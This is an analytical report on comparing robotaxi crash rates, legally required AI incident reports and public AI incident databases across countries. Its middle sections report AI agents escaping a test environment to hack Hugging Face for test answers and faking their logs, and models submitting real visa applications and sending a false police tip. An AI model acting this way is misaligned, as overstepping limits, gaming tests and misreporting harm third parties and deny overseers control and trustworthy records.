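Two problems arise when someone compares robotaxis in two countries by dividing each service's crash rate by that of local human drivers. The division is meant to remove the differences in roads and reporting, so that a service with a ratio of 0.2 would count as safer than one with a ratio of 0.5, wherever they operate. The first problem appears even within the United States.

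The table above compares one company's cars under a single set of federal rules. Phoenix has the second-lowest crash rate and San Francisco the third-lowest. Relative to local drivers' crash rates, San Francisco ranks first and Phoenix fourth, because people in San Francisco crash more than three times as often per mile as people in Phoenix. The comparison with local drivers would be the fairer measure if all of that difference came from harder streets, but if it came from more speeding or drinking, the comparison would make Waymo look better just for operating among worse drivers. Both probably matter, since a robotaxi has to cope with other people's bad driving as well as with the streets.

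The ratio can therefore help a city judge whether a service would drive better than the city's own drivers, but it is less useful to a regulator comparing how well two services drive.

The other problem is the capture share. The published ratio is

(robotaxi rate × share of robotaxi crashes recorded) ÷ (human rate × share of human crashes recorded).

Dividing a robotaxi service's crash rate by the local rate for human drivers corrects for unrecorded crashes only if the country records the same share of both kinds of crash. If it records nearly all robotaxi crashes but police records miss many crashes by human drivers, the robotaxis will look worse than they are, and a good service could look dangerous.

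### Road deaths in China

Figures for road deaths in China differ by a factor of more than four, even though deaths should be the easiest benchmark for human driving to get right. The World Health Organization's *Global Status Report on Road Safety 2018* lists 58,022 officially reported deaths and estimates the actual number for 2016 at 256,180.

Part of the gap comes from different definitions of a traffic death. Chinese police count a death if the victim dies within seven days of the crash, while the WHO allows 30 days. Multiplying the seven-day count by 1.08, the usual conversion, raises the official figure to about 62,700, which closes only about 2% of the gap. Nearly all the rest comes from disagreement about how many deaths the official count misses.

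Suppose a robotaxi service in China has the same number of deaths per km as human drivers do in the official count. The total distance that people drive in China is also uncertain, but it cancels out here because only the number of deaths changes.

| Benchmark for human drivers | Deaths a year | Robotaxi rate ÷ human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Official count, seven days | 58,022 | 1.00 |
| Official count, converted to 30 days | 62,664 | 0.93 |
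| WHO estimate | 256,180 | 0.23 |

Depending on the benchmark, the Chinese service is either no safer than human drivers or 77% safer. The choice of benchmark can also reverse an international ranking. Suppose an American service has half the death rate of local human drivers, and the American count is accurate. Its ratio of 0.5 is better than the Chinese service's ratio of 1 under the official Chinese count, but worse than the Chinese service's ratio of 0.23 under the WHO estimate.

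The ranking in this example depends on whether Chinese police records contain more or less than half of all road deaths, so even a range for that share can be useful. The WHO estimate implies that they contain about a quarter. But that is a national figure, and robotaxis work in cities. If the police miss deaths mainly on rural roads, the official count may be nearly right for Wuhan or Beijing, and multiplying it by four would make a mediocre service look excellent. A regulator would need hospital or death-registration data from the cities where the robotaxis operate.

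The comparison also needs to use the same time limit for deaths in robotaxi crashes as for deaths in crashes of human-driven cars. NHTSA's order sets no time limit for counting a death, but a company must update its report when it learns that an injury was more severe than first reported. If a victim dies 20 days after a crash, the death would count under the American order and the WHO's definition but not under China's.

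The two services can be compared directly, without a human benchmark. A transport ministry weighing applications from Waymo and Baidu could require both to report every air bag deployment, every crash that sent someone to hospital, and their driverless km on city streets. It could then check a sample against insurers' and hospitals' records, and use the human crash rates only as a rough guide to how difficult each city's roads are. Some Chinese companies should already be familiar with this kind of reporting, because Pony.ai and the American subsidiaries of Baidu and the ride-hailing company DiDi are on the federal order's list, though the order covers only their crashes in the United States.

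## Comparing legally required incident reports on general-purpose AI

There is no equivalent of the US crash file for general-purpose AI models, the ones behind chatbots and AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision). The EU and California already require developers of the most advanced models to report some incidents, and New York will from January 2027. But the laws require reports of different events, and the authorities keep most reports confidential.

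### The EU's two reporting duties

The EU's AI Act contains two incident-reporting duties that are easy to confuse. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They will have to report serious incidents to national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. They must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents, as quoted in Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. These reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

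Both articles use the same definition of a serious incident, which is close to the OECD's. It covers incidents that directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that industry has complained about this.

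Only the Article 55 duty has much practical effect so far. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable after older guides, such as Hunton (2025), gave August 2026 as the start of Article 73. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, and Pinsent Masons, a law firm that lists incident reporting among the delayed duties, gives 2 August 2028 for those built into other products. A lawyer could argue that Article 73 already applies, because it is in a different chapter from the postponed rules. But those rules include the ones that determine which systems are high-risk, so hardly anyone could owe a report yet, and a lack of Article 73 reports before December 2027 is not evidence of safety.

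The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers since 2 August 2026. It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have a transitional period, so two similar models may face different rules.

Many developers have also signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for meeting these duties. It gives them two to 15 days to file a first report, depending on the type of harm, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories must also consider near misses, which the Act never mentions, but they do not have to report them. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) identifies three places where the code mentions near misses, including as a reason for a company to reassess its safety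 framework.

### American and Chinese rules

California's law on advanced models, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define these incidents identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" and did not happen in a test designed to elicit it.

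California gives companies 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours when their laws take effect at the beginning of 2027 (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). A company knows less about an incident after three days than after 15, so New York may receive reports of events that later turn out to be below the reporting threshold.

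China requires incident reports mostly through its cybersecurity rules. Under measures in force since 1 November 2025, organisations that run networks in China must report cybersecurity incidents above a certain size, such as those that cause direct losses of more than 5 million yuan or leak the personal data of more than a million people. Most must report within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI also require a provider that finds its service producing illegal content to stop it, correct the model and tell the authorities. Much of that content would be legal in California or the EU, so a count of these reports would partly measure how much speech China prohibits.

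No US federal law clearly requires companies to report when their agents escape control, but the government began building a reporting process in October 2026. Hoefer (2026) describes it in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing a way to disclose them. Days later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of agents.

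Under these practices, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes a significant action that nobody told it to take and that breaches the limits its operator has set. The event counts even if it causes no harm outside the company, but not if an attacker's instructions were the main cause of the agent's behaviour. The agencies also define a "control near miss" as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

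The first table compares what each set of rules covers.

| Rules | Event | Threshold | Near misses | Internal use and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 (mostly from December 2027) | Serious incident with a high-risk system | Death or other serious harm on the Act's list | No | Generally no |
| EU, Article 55 | Serious incident with a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Same list; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Considered under the code, but not reported | Disputed |
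| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Injury, death or catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | Only in the deception category | Yes, except deception that a test was designed to elicit |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
| China, cybersecurity measures | Damage to networks, systems or data | Set by size of loss, leak or disruption | No | Only if it causes such damage |
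| China, generative AI measures | Illegal content | Any that the provider discovers | No | Mainly public services |
| US federal practices | Control incident | Significant uninstructed action that compromises the operator's limits | Yes | Yes |

The second covers what happens to the reports.

| Rules | Deadline | Recipient | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | 2 to 15 days | National authorities | None required |
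| EU, Article 55 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office, sometimes national authorities too | None required |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if urgent | Office of Emergency Services; police or another safety agency if urgent | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state office | No duty to release individual reports |
| China, cybersecurity measures | 4 hours for most, 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Cyberspace or sector authorities | No public file |
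| China, generative AI measures | No fixed number of hours | The authorities responsible for the service | No public file |
| US federal process | "Immediately", according to the task force | NIST, NSA and CISA under the voluntary practices | Not yet settled |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible.

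At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later said in a statement to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

Whether California's law required a report depends on its deception category, since nobody was hurt. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August the research organisation METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes deception easier to argue. The exception for tests doesn't clearly apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would deceive it or attack a real company. The requirement of materially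 increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena think an incident with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of the mass harm described in the statute.

OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. The same event therefore added one report to the EU's file and none to California's:

| Record | Does the break-in count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes | OpenAI reported it, though it may not have had to |
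| California | No | Officials judged it below the threshold |
| New York | Too early; probably not under the new law | Same definition as California's |
| China, if both companies had been Chinese | Probably not | The damage might be too small |
| US federal practices | It would now | The agents broke through their operator's limits |

In the Chinese version of the case, the duty to report would fall mainly on the company in Hugging Face's position, because the cybersecurity measures concern damage to a network. The authorities might therefore record an intrusion without learning that an AI agent had caused it.

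The EU and California were dealing with the same agents and the same company. If a developer sells the same models in both places, differences in the technology can't explain a gap between its two records. Differences in how people use the models could, but the break-in happened inside OpenAI before any customer was involved, so the rules and OpenAI's decision to report explain the whole gap. Waymo and Baidu, by contrast, run different cars on different streets, so a gap between their records could reflect a real difference in safety.

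### Whether OpenAI owed the EU a report

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required OpenAI to report the break-in. Fischer and Presta say the definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover the break-in, since it caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

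It is also unclear whether the Act covers a developer's internal tests. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, but at least one of the models in the break-in was unreleased. The Act also exempts research. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incident could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

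OpenAI had reasons to report the break-in whether or not it was required to. Under the Code of Practice, which it signed in 2025, reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The break-in was already public, so staying silent would have protected little, and a company that fails to file a required report risks a fine.

OpenAI hasn't reported every such event to the EU, however. It filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki, even though Hennis found it hard to fit that event into the legal definition. But a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on an incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). Of these three events, OpenAI formally reported two. A company that read the law as narrowly as possible might have reported none, and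 a very cautious one might have reported all three. EU totals for two developers could therefore differ simply because one had more cautious lawyers.

Reporting an incident can lead to further questions from the regulator. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the AI Office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their summer incidents insufficient and asked for more. Anthropic's model had broken into three outside organisations during tests. In December a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, though some accounts call this an investigation. Formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. If they do, other developers may be less willing to report borderline events, and the EU's count of incidents could fall without any improvement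 in safety.

### Anthropic's unintended model actions

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several things its models had done during tests without being told to. In one case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

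Under California's definition, this would probably not be a critical safety incident, because nobody was hurt and nothing in Hoefer's account suggests that the model was deceiving Anthropic. It would also be hard to fit into the EU's list of serious harms. But Hoefer thinks it looks much like a control incident under the new federal practices, because the model left the practice environment and entered a live government process. If all three authorities published their counts, the federal record could look worst simply because the federal definition is broadest.

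The visa case also shows that a total depends on what counts as one event. The 20 applications could reasonably be counted as 20 events, as two because the model submitted them in two different months, or as one because the same kind of failure caused them all. The Hugging Face break-in raises the same problem, since about 700 agents joined the attack. Counting each affected organisation would give one event for that break-in, but three for the break-ins by Anthropic's model. Before comparing totals, an analyst should check whether both authorities group repeated actions in the same way.

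The totals also depend on how well developers detect incidents. Another of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October. A reporting deadline that starts on discovery would have done little to shorten most of that delay. A competitor that checked its logs every week might report more incidents even if its models behaved equally well.

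Developers have also been looking harder for incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI's disclosure, developers quickly found similar incidents that had gone unnoticed or undisclosed. The disclosures in autumn 2026 are weak evidence that agents had become more likely to escape control, because at least some of the incidents were older ones that companies found by reviewing their records.

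### Why nobody can calculate a rate

For general-purpose AI, the public has neither the number of events nor a measure of exposure. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the German wiki incident, but it wouldn't say when the report arrived or which article of the Act it came under. Outsiders mostly learn of these reports from journalists or the companies. California's annual summary will give totals, but SB 53 exempts individual reports from the state's public records law, so readers won't be able to exclude events that the EU would not have counted.

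An empty Californian record would be very weak evidence that few incidents had occurred. At the August hearing, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Suppose every company is complying, but the reporting threshold is so high that the record captures only 1% of the cases in which an agent escapes control. By the rule of three, a year with no reports would still be compatible with about 300 such cases.

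Exposure is harder to measure, because general-purpose AI has no agreed equivalent of kilometres driven. Three candidates are users, tasks and agent-hours (the total time that agents spend working).

Companies often announce how many users they have. Meta's agent system Muse, for example, quickly passed four million. But someone who asks for a recipe once a month counts the same as someone who leaves ten agents running all day. User numbers also exclude internal testing, where both the Hugging Face break-in and the visa applications happened, so dividing those incidents by the number of customers would not give a meaningful rate.

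Tasks are closer to what the models do, and they include testing. But a task can be a one-line question or a week of programming, and a developer could halve its apparent incident rate by recording each task as two smaller ones.

Agent-hours account for how long an agent has to cause an incident, but they depend on how fast the agent runs. If faster chips let the same agents finish the same work in half the time, incidents per agent-hour double even though the agents behave as before. The measure also counts an hour of summarising emails the same as an hour of hacking practice with the safety filters off.

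The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, developer A mostly runs a chatbot and B mostly runs agents that work for about half an hour at a time.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 10 | 10 |
| Users | 50 million | 5 million |
| Tasks | 1 billion | 200 million |
| Agent-hours | 20 million | 100 million |
| Incidents per million users | 0.2 | 2 |
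| Incidents per 100 million tasks | 1 | 5 |
| Incidents per 10 million agent-hours | 5 | 1 |

B looks ten times worse than A per user and five times worse per task, but A looks five times worse per agent-hour. All three rates are correct, and they measure different things. Someone deciding whether to let agents work unsupervised for long periods would care most about the rate per agent-hour.

For incidents in which agents escape control, agent-hours are probably the best denominator to start with, as long as developers report them separately for internal tests and customer use, for agents with and without internet access, and for periods when safeguards were off. Analysts could then compare incident rates for similar work. Task counts would help show whether a change in the rate came only from faster models. For chatbots that encourage self-harm, the number of conversations about self-harm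 is a better measure, and Mengesha and colleagues have already used it.

California requires large developers to regularly send its Office of Emergency Services assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The state could ask for agent-hours in the same document. It would need to audit the figures, because a developer could look safer by overstating its hours.

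Even with perfect exposure data, counts this small would support few firm comparisons. If a developer reports three incidents, the 95% Poisson interval for the expected number runs from 0.6 to 8.8. The real uncertainty is larger, because the interval assumes that incidents are independent, and hundreds of agents can join the same attack.

### GovAI's proposals and the case against wider duties

In September 2026 the research organisation GovAI published a brief by Zaheed Kara on how to close the gaps that the Hugging Face break-in had exposed. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* makes seven recommendations to policymakers:

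1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent back to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
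7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would affect counts most directly, because they would bring events like the Hugging Face break-in into California's record without anyone having to prove deception or catastrophic risk. Better tracing would help when the victim notices an intrusion but can't tell whose agent did it, or even that an agent did it. If developers had to keep detailed logs, an authority could recount past events under another country's definition. None of the seven recommendations deals with exposure, so GovAI's reforms would improve the counts but wouldn't produce incident rates.

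Arnold and Llerena would also widen the duties, but with more attention to the burden on companies. They suggest companies report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or a security failure. Companies could put most events in periodic reports and, for urgent ones, send a short initial notice while they deal with the problem. They could also anonymise and combine reports. That would make them more willing to report, but combined reports are much less useful for comparisons because nobody can sort the events by severity or type afterwards.

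The main practical objection to wider reporting duties is that they would produce paperwork without much insight. SB 53 already makes large developers file quarterly summaries of their internal risk assessments, even when nothing has changed. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that this could become a formality unless the state analyses and shares what it receives. A near-miss rule could add many more reports, because someone might have to decide whether each attempt by an agent to open a blocked website counted as a near escape.

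Sceptics quoted in *Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database* fear that broad mandates would raise compliance costs and the risk of lawsuits. Hoefer explains that the fear of lawsuits is reasonable because a useful report states what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would also want to know. A company that expects its report to end up in court will write as little as possible.

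This objection is a good argument for GovAI's safe harbours, but a weaker argument against reporting near misses at all. Aviation safety programmes have collected near-miss reports for decades by limiting how regulators can use them against the people who report. The paperwork objection is stronger, though it mostly concerns how much companies must write and how quickly. A quarterly list with one line for each near miss, giving its type and how the company discovered it, would take far less work than a full investigation, and an analyst could sort it.

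The industry's position has shifted. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that tech companies' lobbying helped weaken SB 53 before it passed. In August 2026, after the break-in, OpenAI called for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards", Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says California will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

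If California widened its reporting duties, its count would jump in the first year. Until the EU made the same change, the safest comparison would leave out California's near misses and use only events that both authorities would have counted under their old rules. That would require California to label each report with the category that triggered it.

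## Using public incident databases to compare countries

Authorities keep most legally required reports on AI incidents confidential, so people who want to compare AI failures across countries often start with a public database built from news reports. The three that cover AI in general are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Entries in the last two are easy to count by country, but the counts depend heavily on the choices of journalists and editors as well as on AI failures.

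### How events get into the databases

Volunteers submit the incidents in AIID. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it held 1,460 incidents in 2026, based on 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit an incident after happening to read about it, though some set up keyword alerts or search foreign news with machine translation. Human editors review each submission and try to keep one entry per incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that nearly all the reports in the database are in English.

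AIAAIC also takes submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication, but its scope is wider and includes controversies and events that could have caused harm. Agarwal and Nene looked at six of its entries from 2024 and questioned three. One, about scientific journals that had published papers with AI-generated introductions, did not meet the OECD's definition of an incident. The other two, about Adobe and OpenAI training models on other people's images and videos, would count under the OECD's current wording if the training broke intellectual property law. Six entries are too few to show how common such cases are.

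The OECD's monitor is automated. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes these steps:

1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring service, groups articles about the same happening into "events". The OECD takes those tagged with AI-related concepts such as facial recognition, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
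3. The models sort the individual articles in the same way, using their content instead of the summary. If the articles get different labels, the event takes the most common one.
4. A third model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in the type of harm, its severity and the country where the event occurred. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen by each outlet's ranking in its own country.
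5. The system finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini judges whether any of them belongs with the new event. If none does, the event becomes a new entry.

The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. Later articles are likely to become a separate event, so a death and a lawsuit over it a year later may count as two events.

It is hard to tell how much of each country's press the monitor covers. The methodology page says Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day, while the OECD's announcement of the monitor mentions 150,000 sources and over a million stories. The methodology page also gives two daily totals for new incidents and hazards, about 10 and about 30. It calls the outlets reputable and international but doesn't list them or their languages. The OECD's *Event Registry data*, which explains the method used before November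 2024, refers to English articles. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry on Meta's advertising that cites a Greek-language article, so the monitor now includes at least some articles in other languages.

The method also changed in November 2024, so figures from before and after that date are not directly comparable. The older system used a looser definition, which included AI systems that merely deviated from their expected performance, and it identified the type of harm correctly only 57% of the time in tests. The OECD is relabelling the older events with the new method. Until it finishes, a rise or fall in a country's recorded events across that date may come from the change in labelling.

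### How well the databases agree

Mengesha and colleagues searched both the OECD's monitor and AIID for their study of chatbots and self-harm. For 2025, the monitor returned 77 matching American entries and AIID returned 12. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, only three individual cases were left from the monitor, while six of AIID's entries described individual cases.

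Duplicate entries would distort a comparison of countries even if the monitor covered every newspaper in the world. A death in a country with an active press and frequent lawsuits can produce several entries over a year or two, while a similar death elsewhere may get one week of coverage and one entry.

The databases also differ greatly in size. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. Allmendinger and colleagues merged all three databases and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. More than two-thirds of them, 6,129, were only in the OECD's monitor.

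The databases were merged by first joining records that shared a news article or an AI Incident Database (AIID) number. Records with similar text and dates within 45 days of each other were then grouped, and a language model identified which ones described the same incident. Uncertain matches were kept separate because a wrong merge would erase an incident, so the 9,001 incidents probably still include some duplicates.

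People also disagree about how to classify incidents. Jiao and colleagues had two people label each incident, and on a sample of 150 they measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure, both below the 0.80 that researchers conventionally want before drawing firm conclusions.

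Allmendinger and colleagues used two language models instead. The models' agreement on Cohen's kappa, a similar scale, was 0.88 to 0.90 for the kind of risk but only 0.66 to 0.84 for who had deployed the system. The lower agreement on deployers matters when researchers assign incidents to countries by the company responsible. Two models from the same developer may also make the same mistakes, though the main one agreed closely with a human on 100 incidents. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has its own automated classifier, and its spot checks suggest that about 20% of the classifier's severity scores differ from a human's by one or two points.

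More careful labelling can't settle what counts as one incident. In their 2026 review of open problems in AI incident governance, Sidhu and colleagues find inconsistent practice in definitions, classification, monitoring, reporting and analysis. They consider the lack of standard monitoring and reporting requirements a significant gap. The questions they leave open include when an incident begins and ends, whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes across many deployments.

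The AI Incident Database (AIID) hosts several classification schemes, but its editors haven't applied any of them to the whole database. Sidhu and colleagues think having several schemes can be useful, because one may sort incidents by cause and another by harm. This is less useful for comparing countries, since an analyst needs the same scheme for every entry. Sidhu and colleagues also warn that revising the categories as technology changes can make old and new figures incomparable.

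### What a country's count measures

These databases are unlikely to include a failure unless it has been in the news. The press reports fewer failures where the authorities censor it or companies can easily punish critics. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No single victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the problem.

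Language also limits which news reports databases and studies use. Most of AIID's top sources in May 2024 were American or British, led by the *Guardian*, the *Verge* and the *New York Times*. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) used only articles published in English, even though it was designed to compare how different countries' media cover AI risks.

Where companies are based also affects country counts. Tesla, Facebook, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Cruise were the named deployers that appeared most often in AIID in May 2024, and together they accounted for about a quarter of all incidents. All six are American, and some of them have users almost everywhere. Allmendinger and colleagues describe a case in which changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. The company responsible was American and the harm was in Turkey, so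 the incident could be counted under either country.

Finally, counts rise as people use AI more and journalists write about it more. In a January 2026 talk on the monitor, the OECD reported that the number of incidents and hazards was growing but that their share of all AI-related news events was stable, so the growth could come largely from more AI news. The OECD's 2026 working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the entries into 14 themes and follows each theme's share of media coverage. This is a safer use of the monitor than estimating how often AI fails.

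### Testing a ranking of countries

Agarwal and Nene counted AIAAIC's entries by country in May 2024, when the database had 905. The counts are out of date but can still be used to test how a ranking changes with the method. No EU country was in the top seven, so none could have had more than 18 entries of its own. The table gives Germany 18, the most it could have had. The populations are approximate.

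| Country | Entries | Population (millions) | Entries per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 424 | 340 | 1.25 |
| United Kingdom | 59 | 69 | 0.86 |
| China | 53 | 1,410 | 0.04 |
| India | 21 | 1,440 | 0.01 |
| Canada | 18 | 41 | 0.44 |
| Germany | 18 or fewer | 84 | 0.21 or less |

In entries per person, China drops below Canada, and below Germany too if Germany had at least four entries. The United States still ranks first, with a rate about 33 times China's. AI probably doesn't harm Americans 33 times as often as it harms people in China.

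Ranking countries by entries per user requires the number of AI users in each, but some of the order is clear without it. The United States has eight times as many entries as China, so China could have the higher rate only if there were more than eight American users for every Chinese user. Even if every American used AI, that would mean China had fewer than 43 million users, or 3% of its population. The order of the United States and Britain is less certain, because Britain would have the higher rate if the share of people who use AI were about one and a half times as high in the United States as in Britain.

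The effect of place of harm on the rankings is harder to test, because AIAAIC's country field can mean either where an incident originated or where it mainly had its effects. If just under a third of the American entries described harm in countries other than the United States and Britain, Britain would overtake the United States per head. China would overtake the United States in the total count only if 186 of the 424 American entries described harm in China, which is very unlikely.

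The United States therefore ranks above China however the entries are counted, but this is weak evidence of whose AI is safer. AIAAIC would show these totals if both countries had the same number of failures but it captured eight times as large a share of the American ones. A gap that large is easy to believe, given Chinese censorship and the database's English-language sources.

Anyone who wants newer figures can filter the OECD's monitor by country, but the website limits each download to 100 results, and the analyst would then have to remove duplicates by hand.

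### Estimating missing events from overlapping lists

Epidemiologists can estimate how many cases they have missed by comparing two incomplete lists. The method is called capture-recapture, because ecologists use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and checking how many of the next catch have marks. For two lists of incidents, the estimate is

total events = events on list A × events on list B ÷ events on both.

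Suppose list A has 200 incidents, list B has 150, and 60 are on both. List B contains 60 of A's 200 incidents, or 30%. If B also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is 150 ÷ 0.3 = 500. Together the lists contain 290 different incidents, so the other 210 are on neither list.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on A is no more likely than any other to be on B. Lists drawn from the news break this assumption, because both will probably include a fatal robotaxi crash and omit the credit-scoring model. The two lists in the example could have come from 2,000 incidents, of which only 500 reached the news. The calculation would still give an estimate of 500 and miss the other 1,500.

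Mengesha and colleagues think AIID and the OECD's monitor probably share many of their sources. Some incidents are also copied directly from one database to another. Agarwal and Nene's table of AIID's top submitters lists AIAAIC with 25 incidents. Copying makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If 20 of the 60 shared incidents were on list B only because someone had copied them from A, removing them would leave B with 130 incidents and an overlap of 40, and the estimate would rise from 500 to 650.

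Missed matches have the opposite effect. An analyst who missed 20 of the 60 matches would get an estimate of 200 × 150 ÷ 40 = 750 instead of 500. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

Even perfect matching of incidents between two news-based lists would not make countries comparable. Suppose AI systems fail 1,000 times in each of two countries, but the freer press in one reports 800 of the failures and the press in the other reports 200. The lists would give estimates of about 800 failures for the first country and 200 for the second, so the first would look four times worse.

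A better second list would draw on sources other than the news, such as insurance claims or hospital records. The OECD plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities to its monitor. These could help if the OECD labels them by source, so that analysts can separate them from news reports. They wouldn't be fully independent of the news, since journalists write about court cases and some cases begin with a news story.

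### What the databases are good for

AIID is a poor measure of how often AI harms happen, although its founder, McGregor (2026), calls it the "world's standard measure of AI harms" in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. McGregor built it mainly to stop companies from repeating each other's mistakes, and a single well-documented case can be enough for that.

Jiao and colleagues examined an incident at a school near Baltimore, where an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun. Nobody checked the alert before armed police responded and handcuffed the student. A school authority in another country can ask whether a person checks alerts from its own detectors, even if it doesn't know how common such errors are.

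The databases also help people follow one event across borders. The AI Incident Database's entry 774, on covert influence operations linked to Russia, China, Iran and Israel, lists OpenAI as a developer, the Chinese government among the deployers and the United States among those harmed. A table of incidents by country would have to assign this event to one country or count it several times, while the entry shows the links between countries.

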